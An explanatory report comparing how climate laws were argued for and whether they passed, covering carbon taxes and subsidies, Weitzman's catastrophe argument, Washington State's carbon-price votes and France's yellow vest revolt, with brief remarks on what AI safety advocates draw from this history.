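# Catastrophe, jobs or industrial policy: which arguments pass climate laws, and what follows for AI safety

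## What is the contrast between climate laws that failed and those that passed supposed to show?

Governments that want to cut greenhouse gas emissions can make pollution more expensive or make clean technology cheaper. Economists have mostly favoured the first approach, but voters have often disliked it. Washington State's voters rejected carbon taxes in 2016 and 2018, and a rise in French fuel taxes set off nationwide protests in late 2018. In 2022 the US Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the country's largest climate law, which consists mostly of tax credits. Its backers presented it as a way to create jobs, lower costs and compete with China.

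Many people have concluded from this that the way to pass a climate law is to stop talking about danger. They may be right, but the history alone isn't enough to show it, because these laws differed in what they did and who fought over them as much as in the arguments for them.

### Taxes, permits and subsidies

A carbon tax charges a fixed amount for each tonne of carbon dioxide that a fuel releases when it burns. Governments usually collect it from the companies that import or first sell the fuel, which pass much of the cost on. Coal power then becomes more expensive relative to wind power, and everyone from utilities to commuters has some reason to burn less fuel, without officials deciding who should cut what. A common reference point is $25 a tonne. The Congressional Budget Office has set out a national tax at that rate as an option for US lawmakers, and Washington State's 2016 measure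 would have reached it in its second year.

A US gallon of gasoline (petrol) releases 8,887 grams of carbon dioxide, according to EPA's *Greenhouse Gas Emissions from a Typical Passenger Vehicle*, so a tax of $25 a tonne adds about 22 cents to the price. A typical car emits about 4.6 tonnes a year, so its driver would pay about $115 a year. Carbon Washington (2016), the group behind that year's ballot measure, gave voters a figure of 25 cents a gallon. It also promised to return the money, mainly through a lower sales tax, and estimated that an average family would gain about as much as it lost. But a lower sales tax is less visible to drivers than the price of gasoline, which is posted in large numerals by the roadside.

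Cap-and-trade has a similar effect, but the government sets the quantity of emissions instead of the price. It limits total emissions, lowers the limit each year, and requires firms to hold a permit for every tonne they emit. Firms that can cut emissions cheaply sell their spare permits to firms that cannot, and this trading sets the price. If permits trade at $25 a tonne, the driver again pays about 22 cents more per gallon. The term "carbon price" covers both policies.

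A clean-energy subsidy covers part of the cost of a wind farm, a battery factory or an electric car, usually by reducing somebody's tax bill. The 2022 law offers $3 for each kilogram of hydrogen made with clean power, which was more than double the market price of hydrogen according to Phenomenal World's *Green Industrial Strategy* (2023). Our driver pays nothing extra for gasoline and gets a discount if the next car is electric. The federal government bears the cost. Economists tend to complain that such subsidies are wasteful. Tax Policy Center researchers gave the standard reason when the law passed, which is that much of the money goes to people who would have bought or built the clean product anyway.

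### The argument from catastrophe

Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, did much to develop the economic case from danger. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis weights the damage at each level of warming by its probability, and moderate warming usually dominates the total because it is the most likely. Weitzman argued that unlikely outcomes can dominate instead. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) guessed that if governments acted only gradually, there was a 5% chance of warming passing 10°C within about two centuries and a 1% chance of it passing 20°C. Losses on that scale count for more than their size in dollars, since a dollar is worth more to people who have lost nearly everything. *Fat Tails and the Social Cost of Carbon* (2013) includes a simplified model of this effect. With risk aversion at 2, a common choice among economists, the value of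 cutting one more tonne is proportional to (1 − p)/C + p/c, where p is the probability of catastrophe, C is what people have to live on if things go as expected, and c is what they have after a catastrophe. If C is 1, p is 1% and c is one hundredth, the expected future contributes 0.99 to the sum and the catastrophe contributes 1, so a 1% chance of catastrophe roughly doubles the value of cutting a tonne.

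If the probabilities of ever-worse disasters shrink slowly enough (statisticians call this a fat tail), the model implies that society should pay an infinite amount to avoid one tonne of carbon dioxide. Weitzman called that result absurd but kept it as a warning to analysts who leave the extremes out. He admitted that he had no good answer to why the tail should be fat, and he had earlier described his own probabilities as "unbelievably crude". The argument is therefore good at showing that a small risk deserves attention, but much weaker on how much anyone should pay to reduce it. It is also awkward to put to voters, who would definitely pay now to avoid a disaster that probably would not have happened. Weitzman thought climate change was the most critical potential disaster, but he listed several others that might be comparable, including "runaway computer systems".

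### The popular lesson

A co-benefit frame presents a climate law in terms of its benefits beyond limiting climate change. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, defines a co-benefit as a positive effect on an objective other than the one a policy aims at (quoted in Pathak 2025, *The Assessment of Co-benefits in IPCCs Sixth Assessment Report*). Fewer asthma attacks after a coal plant closes would be an example.

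Industrial policy goes further. Juhász, Lane and Rodrik, economists writing for RIETI, a Japanese research institute, define it as policy that deliberately aims to change the structure of the economy for some public purpose, favouring certain activities over others. When supporters present a climate law as industrial policy, new factories are the main goal, and lower emissions may be a welcome extra.

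The popular lesson is that campaigners who sell taxes on danger lose and those who sell subsidies on jobs win. After the 2022 law passed, Inside Climate News ran a story under the headline *After 25 Years of Futility, Democrats Finally Jettison Carbon Pricing*. The economist Paul Krugman wrote that the country was tackling climate change "with carrots, not sticks, with subsidies, not taxes", and that this was fine. Legal Planet's *Carrots Are More Durable than Sticks* (2024) adds a claim about staying power, on the ground that subsidies build up clean industries, which then lobby for more climate policy. (By 2025 Congress had repealed part of the law, and a presentation for the Environmental Law Institute took up the question of why its carrots did not "stick".)

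These claims are about taxes and subsidies, and they don't establish that talk of jobs was what persuaded people. The usual comparison, between a carbon tax on a Washington State ballot and the Inflation Reduction Act, can't show that either, because the two differed in so many other ways.

The plainest difference is who visibly pays. Drivers see a carbon tax in the price of gasoline, but households see a tax credit only as a discount. Even federal estimates can understate what the credits cost. Official estimates put the Inflation Reduction Act's energy and climate measures at about $369 billion, according to the Aspen Economic Strategy Group's *Will the climate incentives in the IRA be enough*. But Congress left many of the credits uncapped, and Phenomenal World estimated that spending could reach $1 trillion if companies and consumers claimed them fast enough.

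Organised interests (the firms, unions and campaign groups that spend money and time on a law) also had different reasons to get involved. A carbon tax threatens oil companies with large losses, which they fight to avoid, while its benefits are spread so thinly that few firms have much reason to pay for its defence. A subsidy gives particular companies a direct stake in its passage. Washington's measures also needed a majority of the state's voters, whereas the 2022 law needed no public vote but did need every Democrat in an evenly split Senate. By 2022, wind, solar and batteries had also become far cheaper, and rivalry with China had become one of the few subjects on which both parties agreed.

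Campaigners also cannot use every argument for every kind of policy. The argument about competing with China was credible in 2022 partly because the law contained provisions that supported it, such as a requirement that batteries in subsidised electric cars come from North American plants. A fuel tax has no such provision, so the same argument would be less credible for it.

### What the failed campaigns said

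The failed carbon prices are also questionable examples of the catastrophe frame, because their supporters often did not argue for them by warning of catastrophe.

In the Washington Secretary of State's *Voters' Pamphlet*, the state's official booklet of arguments for and against each proposal, supporters of the 2018 measure wrote about children's health, clean air and water, the conduct of big oil companies, and 41,000 jobs. They did not use the word "climate", though their opponents' rebuttal attacked the measure's "deeply flawed approach to climate policy".

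The 2016 campaign was more mixed. In the Washington Secretary of State's *Initiative Measure No. 732* (2016), supporters opened with polluted air and water, threatened forests and harm to children, then promised local jobs and hundreds of dollars a year in sales tax savings. They mentioned climate change several times, but brought up "droughts, fires, and floods" only in the rebuttal, where they called them part of their main argument. Even this differs from Weitzman's argument, which concerns an unlikely disaster, because the supporters wrote that such harms would "definitely" threaten the state.

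An earlier example is the national cap-and-trade bill that the House of Representatives debated in 2009. Speaker Nancy Pelosi's closing appeal was "jobs, jobs, jobs, and jobs" (Office of Nancy Pelosi, *Remember These Four Words For What This Legislation Means*, 2009). When President Obama urged members to vote for the bill, he spoke of green jobs and dependence on foreign oil and did not mention climate change, according to Physics Today's *House narrowly passes climate change bill*. The League of Conservation Voters cited analyses that the bill and that year's stimulus spending would together create nearly 2 million jobs (*Climate Change and Clean Energy*). The House passed the bill by 219 votes to 212. More than forty Democrats voted against it, many of them worried that opponents would call them tax raisers. The Senate did not bring a companion bill to the floor that year.

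The jobs argument may have got the bill through the House, though we can't know whether the bill would have passed without it. The argument did not get a carbon price into law, and a similar argument failed in Washington nine years later.

### Separating frame from instrument

Once the campaigns' own words decide where each case belongs, the US record looks like this:

| | Carbon price | Subsidy-led law |
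|---|---|---|
| Argued mainly from danger | Washington's 2016 carbon tax, in part: voters rejected it | No well-known US case |
| Argued mainly from jobs, health, security or industry | 2009 cap-and-trade bill: passed the House, no Senate vote that year. Washington's 2018 carbon tax: voters rejected it | Inflation Reduction Act, 2022: Congress passed it |

The popular lesson compares the top left cell of this table with the bottom right, so it changes both the frame and the instrument. Isolating the effect of the frame requires a comparison within a column, where the instrument stays the same. In the carbon price column, the measures in both rows failed to become law, which gives little support to the jobs message. In the bottom row, where the arguments were broadly alike, the subsidies passed and the carbon prices did not. That suggests the instrument mattered, or the interests that come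 with it, though three cases are too few to establish this. The main gap in the evidence is the empty cell. Nobody has sold a big subsidy programme mainly on danger, so there is no way to tell whether Congress would have passed one just as readily.

Survey experiments can fill that cell artificially. Researchers show randomly chosen groups the same policy with different reasons attached, so any difference in support beyond chance comes from the reason. In a conjoint experiment, they also vary the policy. People choose between packages in which the cost to households, the use of the money and other features change at random, and the researchers estimate how much each feature affects the choice. These methods can separate the effects of frame and instrument, which real campaigns combine, but they leave out lobbying. Someone who has read one paragraph about jobs has not seen weeks of advertisements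 about the price of gasoline, and majority support in a survey is far from enough to secure a majority in the Senate.

Evidence about organised interests has to come from real contests instead: who spent what, how lawmakers voted, and what happened when a similar instrument met weaker opposition. British Columbia enacted a carbon tax in 2008, and Carbon Washington modelled its proposal on it. Washington's voters chose in 2024 to keep a cap-and-invest law that their legislature had passed. Carbon prices can therefore survive politically in some conditions, so the choice of instrument does not alone determine whether a climate law succeeds.

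People who work on AI policy draw on this history because many of them make an argument like Weitzman's and have to decide whether to lead with it. An energy researcher applies his reasoning directly to AI in Resources' *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence*. A tech founder argues in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) that extinction is the field's "least mobilising frame". Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* takes the trouble with carbon pricing as a sign that AI safety may also have to rely on a patchwork of whatever measures can pass.

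## Why did Washington voters reject carbon taxes twice and then keep a carbon price?

Washington State's voters decided on a carbon price three times in eight years. In 2016 they rejected a carbon tax that would have returned the money through tax cuts, and in 2018 they rejected one that would have paid for green projects. In 2024 about 62% voted to keep a cap-and-invest law that the legislature had passed in 2021. Because all three votes were about charging for carbon in the same state, the reversal is a useful test of what else affects how people vote.

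Washington was a promising place to try a carbon tax. Karceski (2022), in *Efforts to tax carbon in Washington State*, found that the state produces no fossil fuels and gets a larger share of its electricity from carbon-free sources than any other, so its households would be least affected by a nationwide carbon tax. Washington also has no income tax and relies heavily on taxes on purchases, including the second-highest gasoline tax in the country. Karceski suggested that people used to such taxes might accept another. The evidence for this was mixed, because support for a carbon tax was higher in states with high gasoline taxes, but sales taxes and taxes on alcohol and tobacco made no difference.

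### 2016: a tax that returned the money

Initiative 732 (I-732) would have taxed carbon dioxide at $15 a tonne at first and $25 six months later, with annual rises up to $100. Most of the revenue would have gone to cutting the state sales tax from 6.5% to 5.5%. The measure would also have nearly abolished a business tax on manufacturers and added 25% to the federal Earned Income Tax Credit, which supplements the income of low-paid workers. Carbon Washington, the group behind the measure, was led by the economist Yoram Bauman and hoped that moderates and conservatives would accept a carbon tax if the state didn't keep the money.

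The plan divided the left. The Alliance for Jobs and Clean Energy, a coalition of environmental, labour and social justice groups, wanted to spend carbon revenue on green jobs and on helping poorer communities. After Carbon Washington unexpectedly gathered more than 350,000 signatures, the two groups discussed a compromise but failed to reach one (Anderson, Marinescu and Shor, 2019, *Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?*). The Alliance then opposed the measure, as did the state Democratic Party and the State Labor Council. Koch Industries and the Association of Washington Business also opposed it.

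The Sierra Club's state chapter took a "Do Not Support" position on I-732, which stopped short of opposition. It complained that the measure's design had not centred on the people most exposed to pollution, and it cited a state forecast that I-732 would reduce revenue by about $200 million a year. The Nation's *The Carbon Tax on the Ballot in Washington State* argued that a tax whose proceeds fund tax cuts cannot pay for large green investments. Supporters included the Audubon Society, the climate scientist James Hansen and George Shultz, a Republican former secretary of state. Sightline (2016), a regional think tank, judged I-732 "a worthy policy" despite its weaknesses.

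This campaign was cheap compared with what followed. Supporters spent $3.2 million and opponents spent $1.4 million, including $450,000 from Kaiser Aluminum. (Sightline later reported roughly the same totals with the two sides swapped. This report uses Anderson and colleagues' figures because they include a breakdown of the main donors.) The measure won 40.75% of the vote.

### 2018: a fee that paid for green projects

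The legislature then tried to pass a carbon tax, but the bill fell short on 1 March 2018 after losing the support of groups such as the Quinault Indian Nation, according to an article republished by Naked Capitalism (2018). Governor Jay Inslee was more hopeful about that autumn's ballot measure, saying that the public often "transforms faster than politicians recognize". Voters rejected the measure, and the legislature later adopted a carbon price before the public had voted for one.

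The Alliance had written the new measure, Initiative 1631 (I-1631), which would have charged $15 a tonne from 2020, rising by $2 a year. It would have put 70% of the revenue towards clean air and energy, 25% towards water and forests, and 5% towards local communities. State law classed the charge as a fee because the money could go only to such purposes, according to Ballotpedia's *Washington Initiative 1631, Carbon Emissions Fee Measure (2018)*. The Alliance hoped that avoiding the word "tax" would help, but the opposing campaign used it anyway, warning on its website of a "New $2.3 Billion Energy Tax on Washington Consumers".

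This time the environmental movement was largely united. 350.org, Climate Solutions and the Washington Environmental Council had withheld support from I-732 but backed I-1631. Carbon Washington also backed I-1631. Some people who liked carbon taxes in general still thought this one was badly designed, and Kaufman (2018) weighed their complaints in *A Carbon Tax Under Real-World Constraints*.

Supporters of I-1631 spent $16.4 million, including $3.4 million from the Nature Conservancy and $1 million each from Bill Gates and Michael Bloomberg. Opponents spent $31.6 million. BP gave $13.15 million, Phillips 66 $7.2 million and Andeavor $6.1 million, together more than four fifths of the opposition's total. All three companies ran refineries in Washington. Sightline's *I-1631 Didn’t Pass, but Neither Do Most of Voters’ Tax or Fee* (2018) observed that no initiative in the state had ever won against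 so much opposition spending. I-1631 received 43.4% of the vote.

### What the precinct results show

Anderson and colleagues studied both defeats using results from 6,038 precincts, the small districts in which Washington counts its votes. They matched these results to census data on age, income, housing and commuting. They also gave each precinct a single ideology score, from liberal to conservative, based on its votes on twelve other ballot measures, such as those on gun control and the minimum wage.

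That score accounted for 91% of the variation between precincts in support for the carbon taxes, and the Republican share of the 2016 presidential vote accounted for 87%. Support fell by about 81 percentage points from the most liberal precinct to the most conservative.

Cost mattered too. Precincts where more people drove to work or lived in large homes were less favourable. The researchers estimated that the taxes would cost an average of $266 per person per year in higher energy bills, based on an average charge of about $50 a tonne over the years. That was enough to turn the average precinct against the measures, but because the burden was similar across the state, it did little to explain differences between precincts and couldn't account for the gap between liberal Seattle and the conservative east. Voters seem to have ignored the promised benefits. The 2016 sales tax cut, which was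 meant to offset the cost for a typical family, had no detectable value to them. These dollar figures depend on the strong assumption that, once the other variables are accounted for, driving and living in a large home affect votes only through energy bills.

The use of the money shifted support as each campaign had expected. In the most liberal tenth of the electorate, the 2018 measure, I-1631, did 12.5 points better than the 2016 one. Gains across the more liberal 60% of the electorate added 3.35 points to the statewide vote, while losses in the more conservative 40% subtracted 0.66 points. The researchers estimated that I-1631 would still have lost, with 47.6%, if all of the more liberal precincts had moved as far as the most liberal ones did. Spending the money on green projects was therefore slightly more popular than returning it, but neither version was close to a majority.

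The 91% figure describes precincts, not individual voters. Averaging over hundreds of voters removes most of their individual differences, so a broad measure like ideology explains much more of the variation between precincts than between people. In the researchers' own survey, a similar score built from people's answers on 53 issues accounted for only 28% of the variation in individual support.

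The results also can't isolate the effect of how each measure would have used its revenue, because so much else changed between the two elections. Total campaign spending rose from $4.6 million to $48 million, and the second vote took place in a midterm rather than a presidential year. The results can't show whether a different argument would have worked better either, because both campaigns were statewide and left no unexposed precincts for comparison.

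### Did the campaigns cost 20 points?

The best-known finding from this research is that Washington's campaigns reduced support for a carbon tax by 20 points. It comes from a separate online survey that Anderson and colleagues ran the day before and the day of the 2018 election. They recruited about 4,000 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and asked them about a measure worded like I-1631.

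Respondents in Washington were about 20 points less likely to support the carbon tax than people elsewhere with similar ideology and demographics. On eleven other environmental questions, such as whether to rejoin the Kyoto climate treaty, they were no less favourable than similar people in other states, which suggests that the gap did not come from weaker support for environmental policy in general. The researchers repeated the comparison for each of the other 49 states and found no shortfall as large. They concluded that exposure to two real campaigns had turned Washingtonians against the tax.

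I find the direction of this result convincing and the size much less so.

The standard error was 5 points, so anything from about 10 to 30 points would fit the data. Washington has roughly 2% of the US population, so the sample probably included fewer than a hundred of its residents. The estimate of the campaigns' effect also includes the effect of anything else that set Washingtonians apart on this question, such as knowing that they might really have to pay.

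Marinescu, Anderson and Shor (2019) adjusted their sample to resemble the electorate, but it still predicted 66% support in Washington, compared with the actual 43%. In *It's Ideology, Stupid*, they acknowledged that they could not tell which parts of the campaigns changed people's minds. Voters might have responded to the advertising, or learned what the policy was and disliked it. The abstract of the journal version (Anderson, Marinescu and Shor 2023) kept the finding about ideology but left out the 20-point figure, and described energy costs as only a partial explanation for the average voter's opposition.

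### 2024: a vote on a law that already existed

After the second defeat, supporters of a carbon price went back to the legislature. Climate activists disagreed again, and InvestigateWest reported that some preferred a carbon tax or direct regulation to a market in permits. But the legislature passed the Climate Commitment Act in 2021. The act created a version of cap-and-trade in which the state auctions many of the permits and invests the proceeds. Proponents credited years of consultation with businesses, unions, tribes and green groups, according to InvestigateWest. BP, the largest donor against I-1631, supported the new law.

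Washington held its first auctions in 2023. The price reached $63 a tonne that year, and the state raised nearly $2 billion (Ford 2026, *Washington nears final step in joining California-Quebec carbon market*). If fuel suppliers pass on the whole cost, that price adds about 56 cents to a gallon of gasoline, more than twice what Carbon Washington had told voters to expect from I-732.

Brian Heywood, a hedge fund manager, financed Initiative 2117 (I-2117) to repeal the law and forbid the state from replacing it with a similar one. His campaign called the programme a hidden gas tax and used the slogan "Vote yes, pay less". Defenders of the law talked about clean air, wildfire prevention and transport projects that would lose their funding. They raised about $16 million, with help from Gates and the Nature Conservancy, and had a clear financial advantage. The ballot included a statement that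 repeal would reduce funding for transport, clean air and renewable energy. Some of the programme's revenue had already reached households, including through $200 credits on the electricity bills of people with low and moderate incomes.

### Which explanations survive?

Some of the obvious explanations fit two of the votes but not the third.

| | 2016 | 2018 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side that spent more | For the carbon price | Against it | For it |
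| Environmental groups | Divided | Mostly united | Mostly united |
| Oil companies' campaign against it | Small | Very large | No major campaign |
| Result of a "no" majority | No carbon price | No carbon price | Carbon price stays |
| Share voting for the carbon price | 40.8% | 43.4% | About 62% |

Ideology predicts well which precincts supported a carbon price in a given year, but it can't explain why support rose nearly 19 points in six years, because Washington did not become that much more liberal. The share voting to keep the law was about 5 points higher than Kamala Harris's share of the state's presidential vote that day, so some people who did not vote for her must have voted to keep the law.

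Oil money is a more plausible cause, at least of the 2018 result. Anderson and colleagues cite research on California which found that when opponents spend twice as much as supporters, an initiative that starts with 51% support ends up with about 40%. The refiners' absence in 2024 surely helped the carbon price survive. But I-732 faced little organised spending in 2016 and did worse than I-1631, which faced a great deal in 2018. The split on the left may have hurt I-732, although uniting the left in 2018 brought a gain of under 3 points, against much better-funded opponents.

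The arguments are an even weaker explanation. Supporters of I-1631 had also talked mainly about health, clean air and jobs, and they lost. Supporters of the carbon price won with a similar case in 2024, when voters were deciding whether to keep a policy they already had.

That difference in the question fits all three results, because a majority voted "no" each time, and in 2024 "no" meant keeping the carbon price. Before the 2024 vote, Anderson and colleagues had suggested that cautious voters prefer the arrangement they know. Washington's history supports this. Sightline counted twenty citizens' initiatives to raise taxes or fees between 1914 and 2017, and voters passed five. In 2024, about 64% of voters also opposed repealing a capital gains tax that the legislature had passed in 2021. But caution does not explain every result, because voters narrowly passed a measure on the same ballot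 to protect access to natural gas.

The money may have mattered for a related reason. In 2016 and 2018 voters placed almost no value on benefits that campaigners promised them. By 2024 the benefits included actual bus services and bill credits, and repeal would take them away. This account is plausible, but the statewide result can't separate it from a general preference for leaving things alone. A better test would compare places that had received a lot of the money with similar places that had received little. (Whether spending creates lasting political support is a wider question, and the Inflation Reduction Act provides a harder test of it.)

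Washington's legislature enacted a carbon price without first winning a statewide vote, which gave the programme time to start operating before voters judged it. Legislation could also fail, as the legislature's own bill had in 2018. To pass, it needed companies that had been willing to spend heavily against a ballot measure to accept it, or at least to hold back from fighting it.

### The programme since the vote

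Permit prices fell sharply during the repeal campaign, when repeal could soon have made them worthless, and recovered after the vote. In September 2025 permits sold for $64.30 each, and the auction raised about $446 million, according to the Washington Department of Ecology's *September Cap-and-Invest auction results announced* (2025). Washington had the most expensive gasoline in the country that week, according to The Center Square's *Carbon auction raises $446M as WA faces highest gas prices in nation*. At $64.30 a permit, the programme could account for up to 57 cents a gallon, on top of the state's high fuel tax.

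Permit prices peaked at $70 in December 2025 and have since dropped. Jones (2026), in *Washington Cap-and-Invest sees lowest prices in years following linkage agreement*, reports that permits sold for $39.50 in September 2026, down from $64.56 in June. Jones, who writes for the Environmental Defense Fund, a supporter of the programme, thinks firms are anticipating a merger with the larger and cheaper market that California and Québec share. Permits in that market sold for $32.88 in November 2026, according to Ministère de l'Environnement's *Results of the November 18, 2026 Québec and California Carbon Markets Auction* (2026). The three governments signed an agreement in June 2026 to link their markets and aim to operate a joint market by November 2027. Washington finished its rules in September, but California and Québec still have to change theirs.

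Governor Bob Ferguson presents the merger as "smart economics" that will create well-paid jobs (Washington Office of the Governor, *Washington Governor Bob Ferguson and California Governor Gavin Newsom take next steps*, 2026). At the California price, the cost to drivers would fall to about 29 cents a gallon, which would weaken the best argument for repeal. But the state would also earn less from each permit, leaving less money for the projects that voters were told they would lose under repeal. The September 2026 auction was expected to raise only about $110 million, a quarter of the amount a year earlier, partly because the state offered far fewer permits.

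## Why did a fuel tax rise set off a revolt in France?

France had taxed carbon for more than four years when drivers rebelled in November 2018. Parliament had passed the tax without a referendum, as Washington State's legislature later did with cap-and-invest. But the French protesters forced the government to cancel every planned increase.

### A tax inside other taxes

Since 2014 France has set its duties on petrol, diesel, gas and heating oil partly by the carbon in each fuel. This carbon tax, which officials call the carbon component, is included in the fuel duty, so drivers do not see it as a separate item. According to the Ministère de l'Écologie's *Guide 2026 sur la fiscalité des énergies* (2026), it started at €7 a tonne and rose every year, reaching €30.50 in 2017 and €44.60 in 2018. The government planned to raise it to about €55 in 2019 and €86.20 in 2022, on the way to a target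 of €100 in 2030. The tax raised €5.4 billion in 2017, according to I4CE's *La Contribution Climat Energie en France* (2022).

An earlier version would have returned money to households. In December 2009 parliament voted for a tax of €17 a tonne, with a flat yearly payment of €46 for each adult in areas with urban public transport, €61 for each adult elsewhere, and €10 for each dependant. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, struck the tax down eleven days later because it exempted large industrial plants, which then received EU emission permits for free. When the government tried again in 2014, it adjusted existing fuel duties instead and included no universal payment.

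### How the protests began

Diesel drivers faced a second increase because France had long taxed diesel more lightly than petrol, and the government began to close the gap in 2016. In January 2018 the two changes together added nearly 8 cents to a litre of diesel, including value added tax (VAT), and about 4 cents to a litre of petrol. Oil prices then rose, and fuel prices peaked in October. Another tax increase was due in January 2019.

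The same government had just cut taxes for the rich. In January 2018 it replaced the wealth tax, which had covered financial assets, with a narrower tax on property. The economist Douenne reports that cuts to taxes on labour and capital in this period mainly benefited high-income households, especially those at the very top.

A petition against fuel prices drew massive support, and in November hundreds of thousands of people began to protest. They wore the yellow vests that French drivers have to keep in their cars, gathered every day at roundabouts and toll booths, and marched in Paris on Saturdays. Their complaints soon widened to the cost of living and the country's elites. The government suspended the carbon tax increases in December, according to Alternatives Economiques (2022), and later abandoned them. It also dropped three further increases in diesel tax.

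The French opposition grew from a petition, unlike the oil-funded campaign against Washington's I-1631 that same autumn. The French case suggests that a carbon price can fail without a rich industry campaigning against it.

### What the increase would have cost

The planned increases would have affected households very differently. In the official data used by Douenne and Fabre, in *Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion*, a quarter of households drove 4,000 km a year or less and a quarter drove 20,000 km or more. Suppose that a rural commuter drives 20,000 km in a diesel car and a city household drives 4,000 km in a petrol car, and that both cars use 6.5 litres per 100 km, the typical figure. Burning a litre of petrol releases about 2.35 kg of carbon dioxide and burning a litre of diesel about 2.7 kg. If suppliers pass on all of the tax, and the state adds 20% VAT as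 usual, the yearly costs are as follows:

| | Rural commuter | City household |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel used per year | 1,300 litres of diesel | 260 litres of petrol |
| Carbon component at the 2018 rate | €187 | €33 |
| Added by the January 2019 increase | €84 | €8 |
| Added by 2022 under the full plan | about €300 | about €30 |

The tax increases would have cost the commuter about ten times as much as the city household. The commuter burns five times as much fuel, and the diesel increases account for most of the remaining difference.

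Heating could widen the gap. Douenne and Fabre's estimates imply that an increase of €50 a tonne would add about €230 a year to the cost of heating a 100-square-metre home with oil. Someone in a flat with electric heating would pay nothing extra, because the carbon component does not apply to electricity.

Poorer households also lost more relative to their incomes. Douenne estimated that the share of income lost to the tax increases between 2016 and 2018 was 2.6 times as large for the poorest tenth of households as for the richest tenth, before accounting for how the state used the revenue.

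### Would returning the money have helped?

Many economists think the answer is a "tax and dividend", in which the state returns the revenue in equal payments to every adult. Rich households burn more fuel, so they pay more than they get back, while most others gain money. Douenne and Fabre (2020), in *Yellow Vests, Carbon Tax Aversion, and Biased Beliefs*, tested whether French people would accept this. In February and March 2019, while the protests continued, they surveyed 3,002 people chosen to match the population on characteristics such as age, education and region.

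The researchers asked people about raising the carbon tax by €50 a tonne. They said that petrol would cost 11 cents more per litre and diesel 13 cents more, that gas would cost 13% more and heating oil 15% more, and that each adult would receive €110 a year. Of those asked, 10% approved, 70% disapproved, and the rest did not know or did not answer.

Using official data on household spending, the researchers calculated that about 70% of households would gain money, but only 14% of respondents thought theirs would. After adjusting for household size, respondents expected an average loss of €89 a year, compared with a calculated gain of €24.

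The 70% figure makes the policy look a little better than it is. It counts only money, so a family that saves on gas by living in a colder house may count as a winner. It also assumes that suppliers absorb a fifth of the tax. But the researchers found that most people would have been too pessimistic even if nobody had cut their fuel use.

People were also mistaken about fairness. The policy would have helped poorer households most, but only 19% of respondents thought the poorest would benefit.

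Only 17% of respondents thought the policy would be effective against pollution and climate change. Douenne and Fabre count the doubts about its effectiveness as mistaken too, but these are more defensible, since by their own estimate the tax would have cut French emissions by only 0.8%. Respondents' guesses about how far drivers would cut back were close to economists' estimates, so many may have thought the effect was too small to matter.

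### Why information changed so little

The researchers then tried to correct these beliefs. They used each respondent's home, heating and driving to predict whether the household would gain or lose, and told people that such predictions were right five times out of six. Among those who had expected to lose and were told they would probably gain, only 12% came to believe it. But in the small group who had expected to gain and were told they would probably lose, about 80% accepted the prediction.

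Other information did little better. Telling people that scientists agreed a carbon tax would reduce pollution cut the share who dismissed it as ineffective by about 5 percentage points. Explaining that the policy favoured the poor had no overall effect, but people who had greatly overestimated their own losses became more likely to think the policy unfair.

Members of the yellow vest movement were about 17 percentage points less likely than its opponents to correct a mistaken belief. The gap between supporters and opponents of the tax in how well they took in the new information was larger among more educated respondents. Douenne and Fabre took this as evidence of motivated reasoning, in which people find reasons to keep a view they already hold. In the abstract of the published article, *Yellow vests, pessimistic beliefs, and carbon tax aversion* (2022), they say more cautiously that distrust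 or uncertainty could also explain the results. Distrust seems reasonable here. The survey presented the plan as one that the government was studying, and a person who doubts that the government will keep paying the €110 has good reason to ignore a calculation that includes it.

Changes in belief did affect support. To measure the effect, Douenne and Fabre also offered versions that paid only people below a certain income, and partly randomised the cut-off. For example, someone poorer than 65% of the population was equally likely to see a version that paid the poorest 40%, which included them, or one that paid only the poorest 30%, which did not. Comparing such people, the researchers estimated that being convinced of a personal gain made people about 50 percentage points more likely to accept the policy, meaning that they did not answer "no".

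The payment itself made much less difference. In the version for the poorest 20%, 43% of those who would be paid accepted the policy, compared with 36% of those who would not. Evidently, many people who were eligible for the payment still expected to lose money overall. The 2020 working paper estimated that as many as 90% would approve if they held no mistaken beliefs about the policy, but that estimate is little guide to what a government could achieve, since the researchers had just shown that people rarely changed their minds.

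### What were people angry about?

The survey took place after the revolt began, so it can't directly show the cause. Opinion had changed a lot by then. *French attitudes on climate change, carbon taxation and other climate policies* (Douenne and Fabre, 2020) reports that in July 2018, 48% of French people told the state environment agency that raising the carbon tax was desirable. The 2019 question also spelled out the costs, which lowered approval. When the same respondents were asked about a carbon tax with its revenue returned to all households, but with no mention of fuel prices, 37% approved, compared with 10% when the costs were spelled out.

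Doubts about climate change explain little of the opposition. Only 4% of respondents denied that the climate was changing. About 65% expected the consequences of doing nothing to be at least "grave", including 19% who expected humanity to disappear. In December 2018 a campaign against the state's inaction on the environment gathered more than two million signatures in a month. Many people therefore rejected the tax even though they believed climate change was dangerous.

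A more convincing explanation is that the tax imposed real costs on people who could not easily avoid them. Of the respondents who commuted by car, 58% said they could not switch to public transport, walking or cycling. The most common objection to the tax and dividend, chosen by 47%, was that it would penalise rural households. Desquinabo (2025), writing for the Institut Rousseau, a French think tank, estimated that energy tax increases since 2013 had cost the most exposed households more than €1,000 a year.

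An equal payment doesn't fully solve this problem. Douenne calculated that a quarter of the poorest tenth of households would still lose more than €32 a year, after adjusting for household size, while half of the richest tenth would lose less than €28. Losses depend heavily on where people live and how they heat their homes, and the state can't easily identify everyone who would lose.

Distrust was almost as common a complaint, with 43% in the survey calling the policy a pretext for raising taxes. The government had made that charge easy to believe by using most of the extra carbon revenue for its general budget. Desquinabo found that only 20% of the added energy taxes went to helping households move away from fossil fuels.

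iFRAP (2020), a think tank that favours lower taxes, put the revolt down to exasperation with taxes in general, noting that direct taxes on households had risen by more than €60 billion between 2010 and 2017. General resentment probably helped the movement spread. It is a weaker explanation of why the protests began over fuel, because much of that increase came from income tax, which fewer than half of French households pay.

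These explanations are compatible if the order of events matters. In 2018 there was no dividend, so drivers who expected to lose from the carbon tax were mostly right. Douenne and Fabre measured mistaken beliefs about a fairer plan, among people who had just fought an unfair one. The two economists suggest that pessimism left over from earlier reforms can turn people against better ones. If so, a dividend might have worked much better in 2014 than in 2019, though nobody can test that now.

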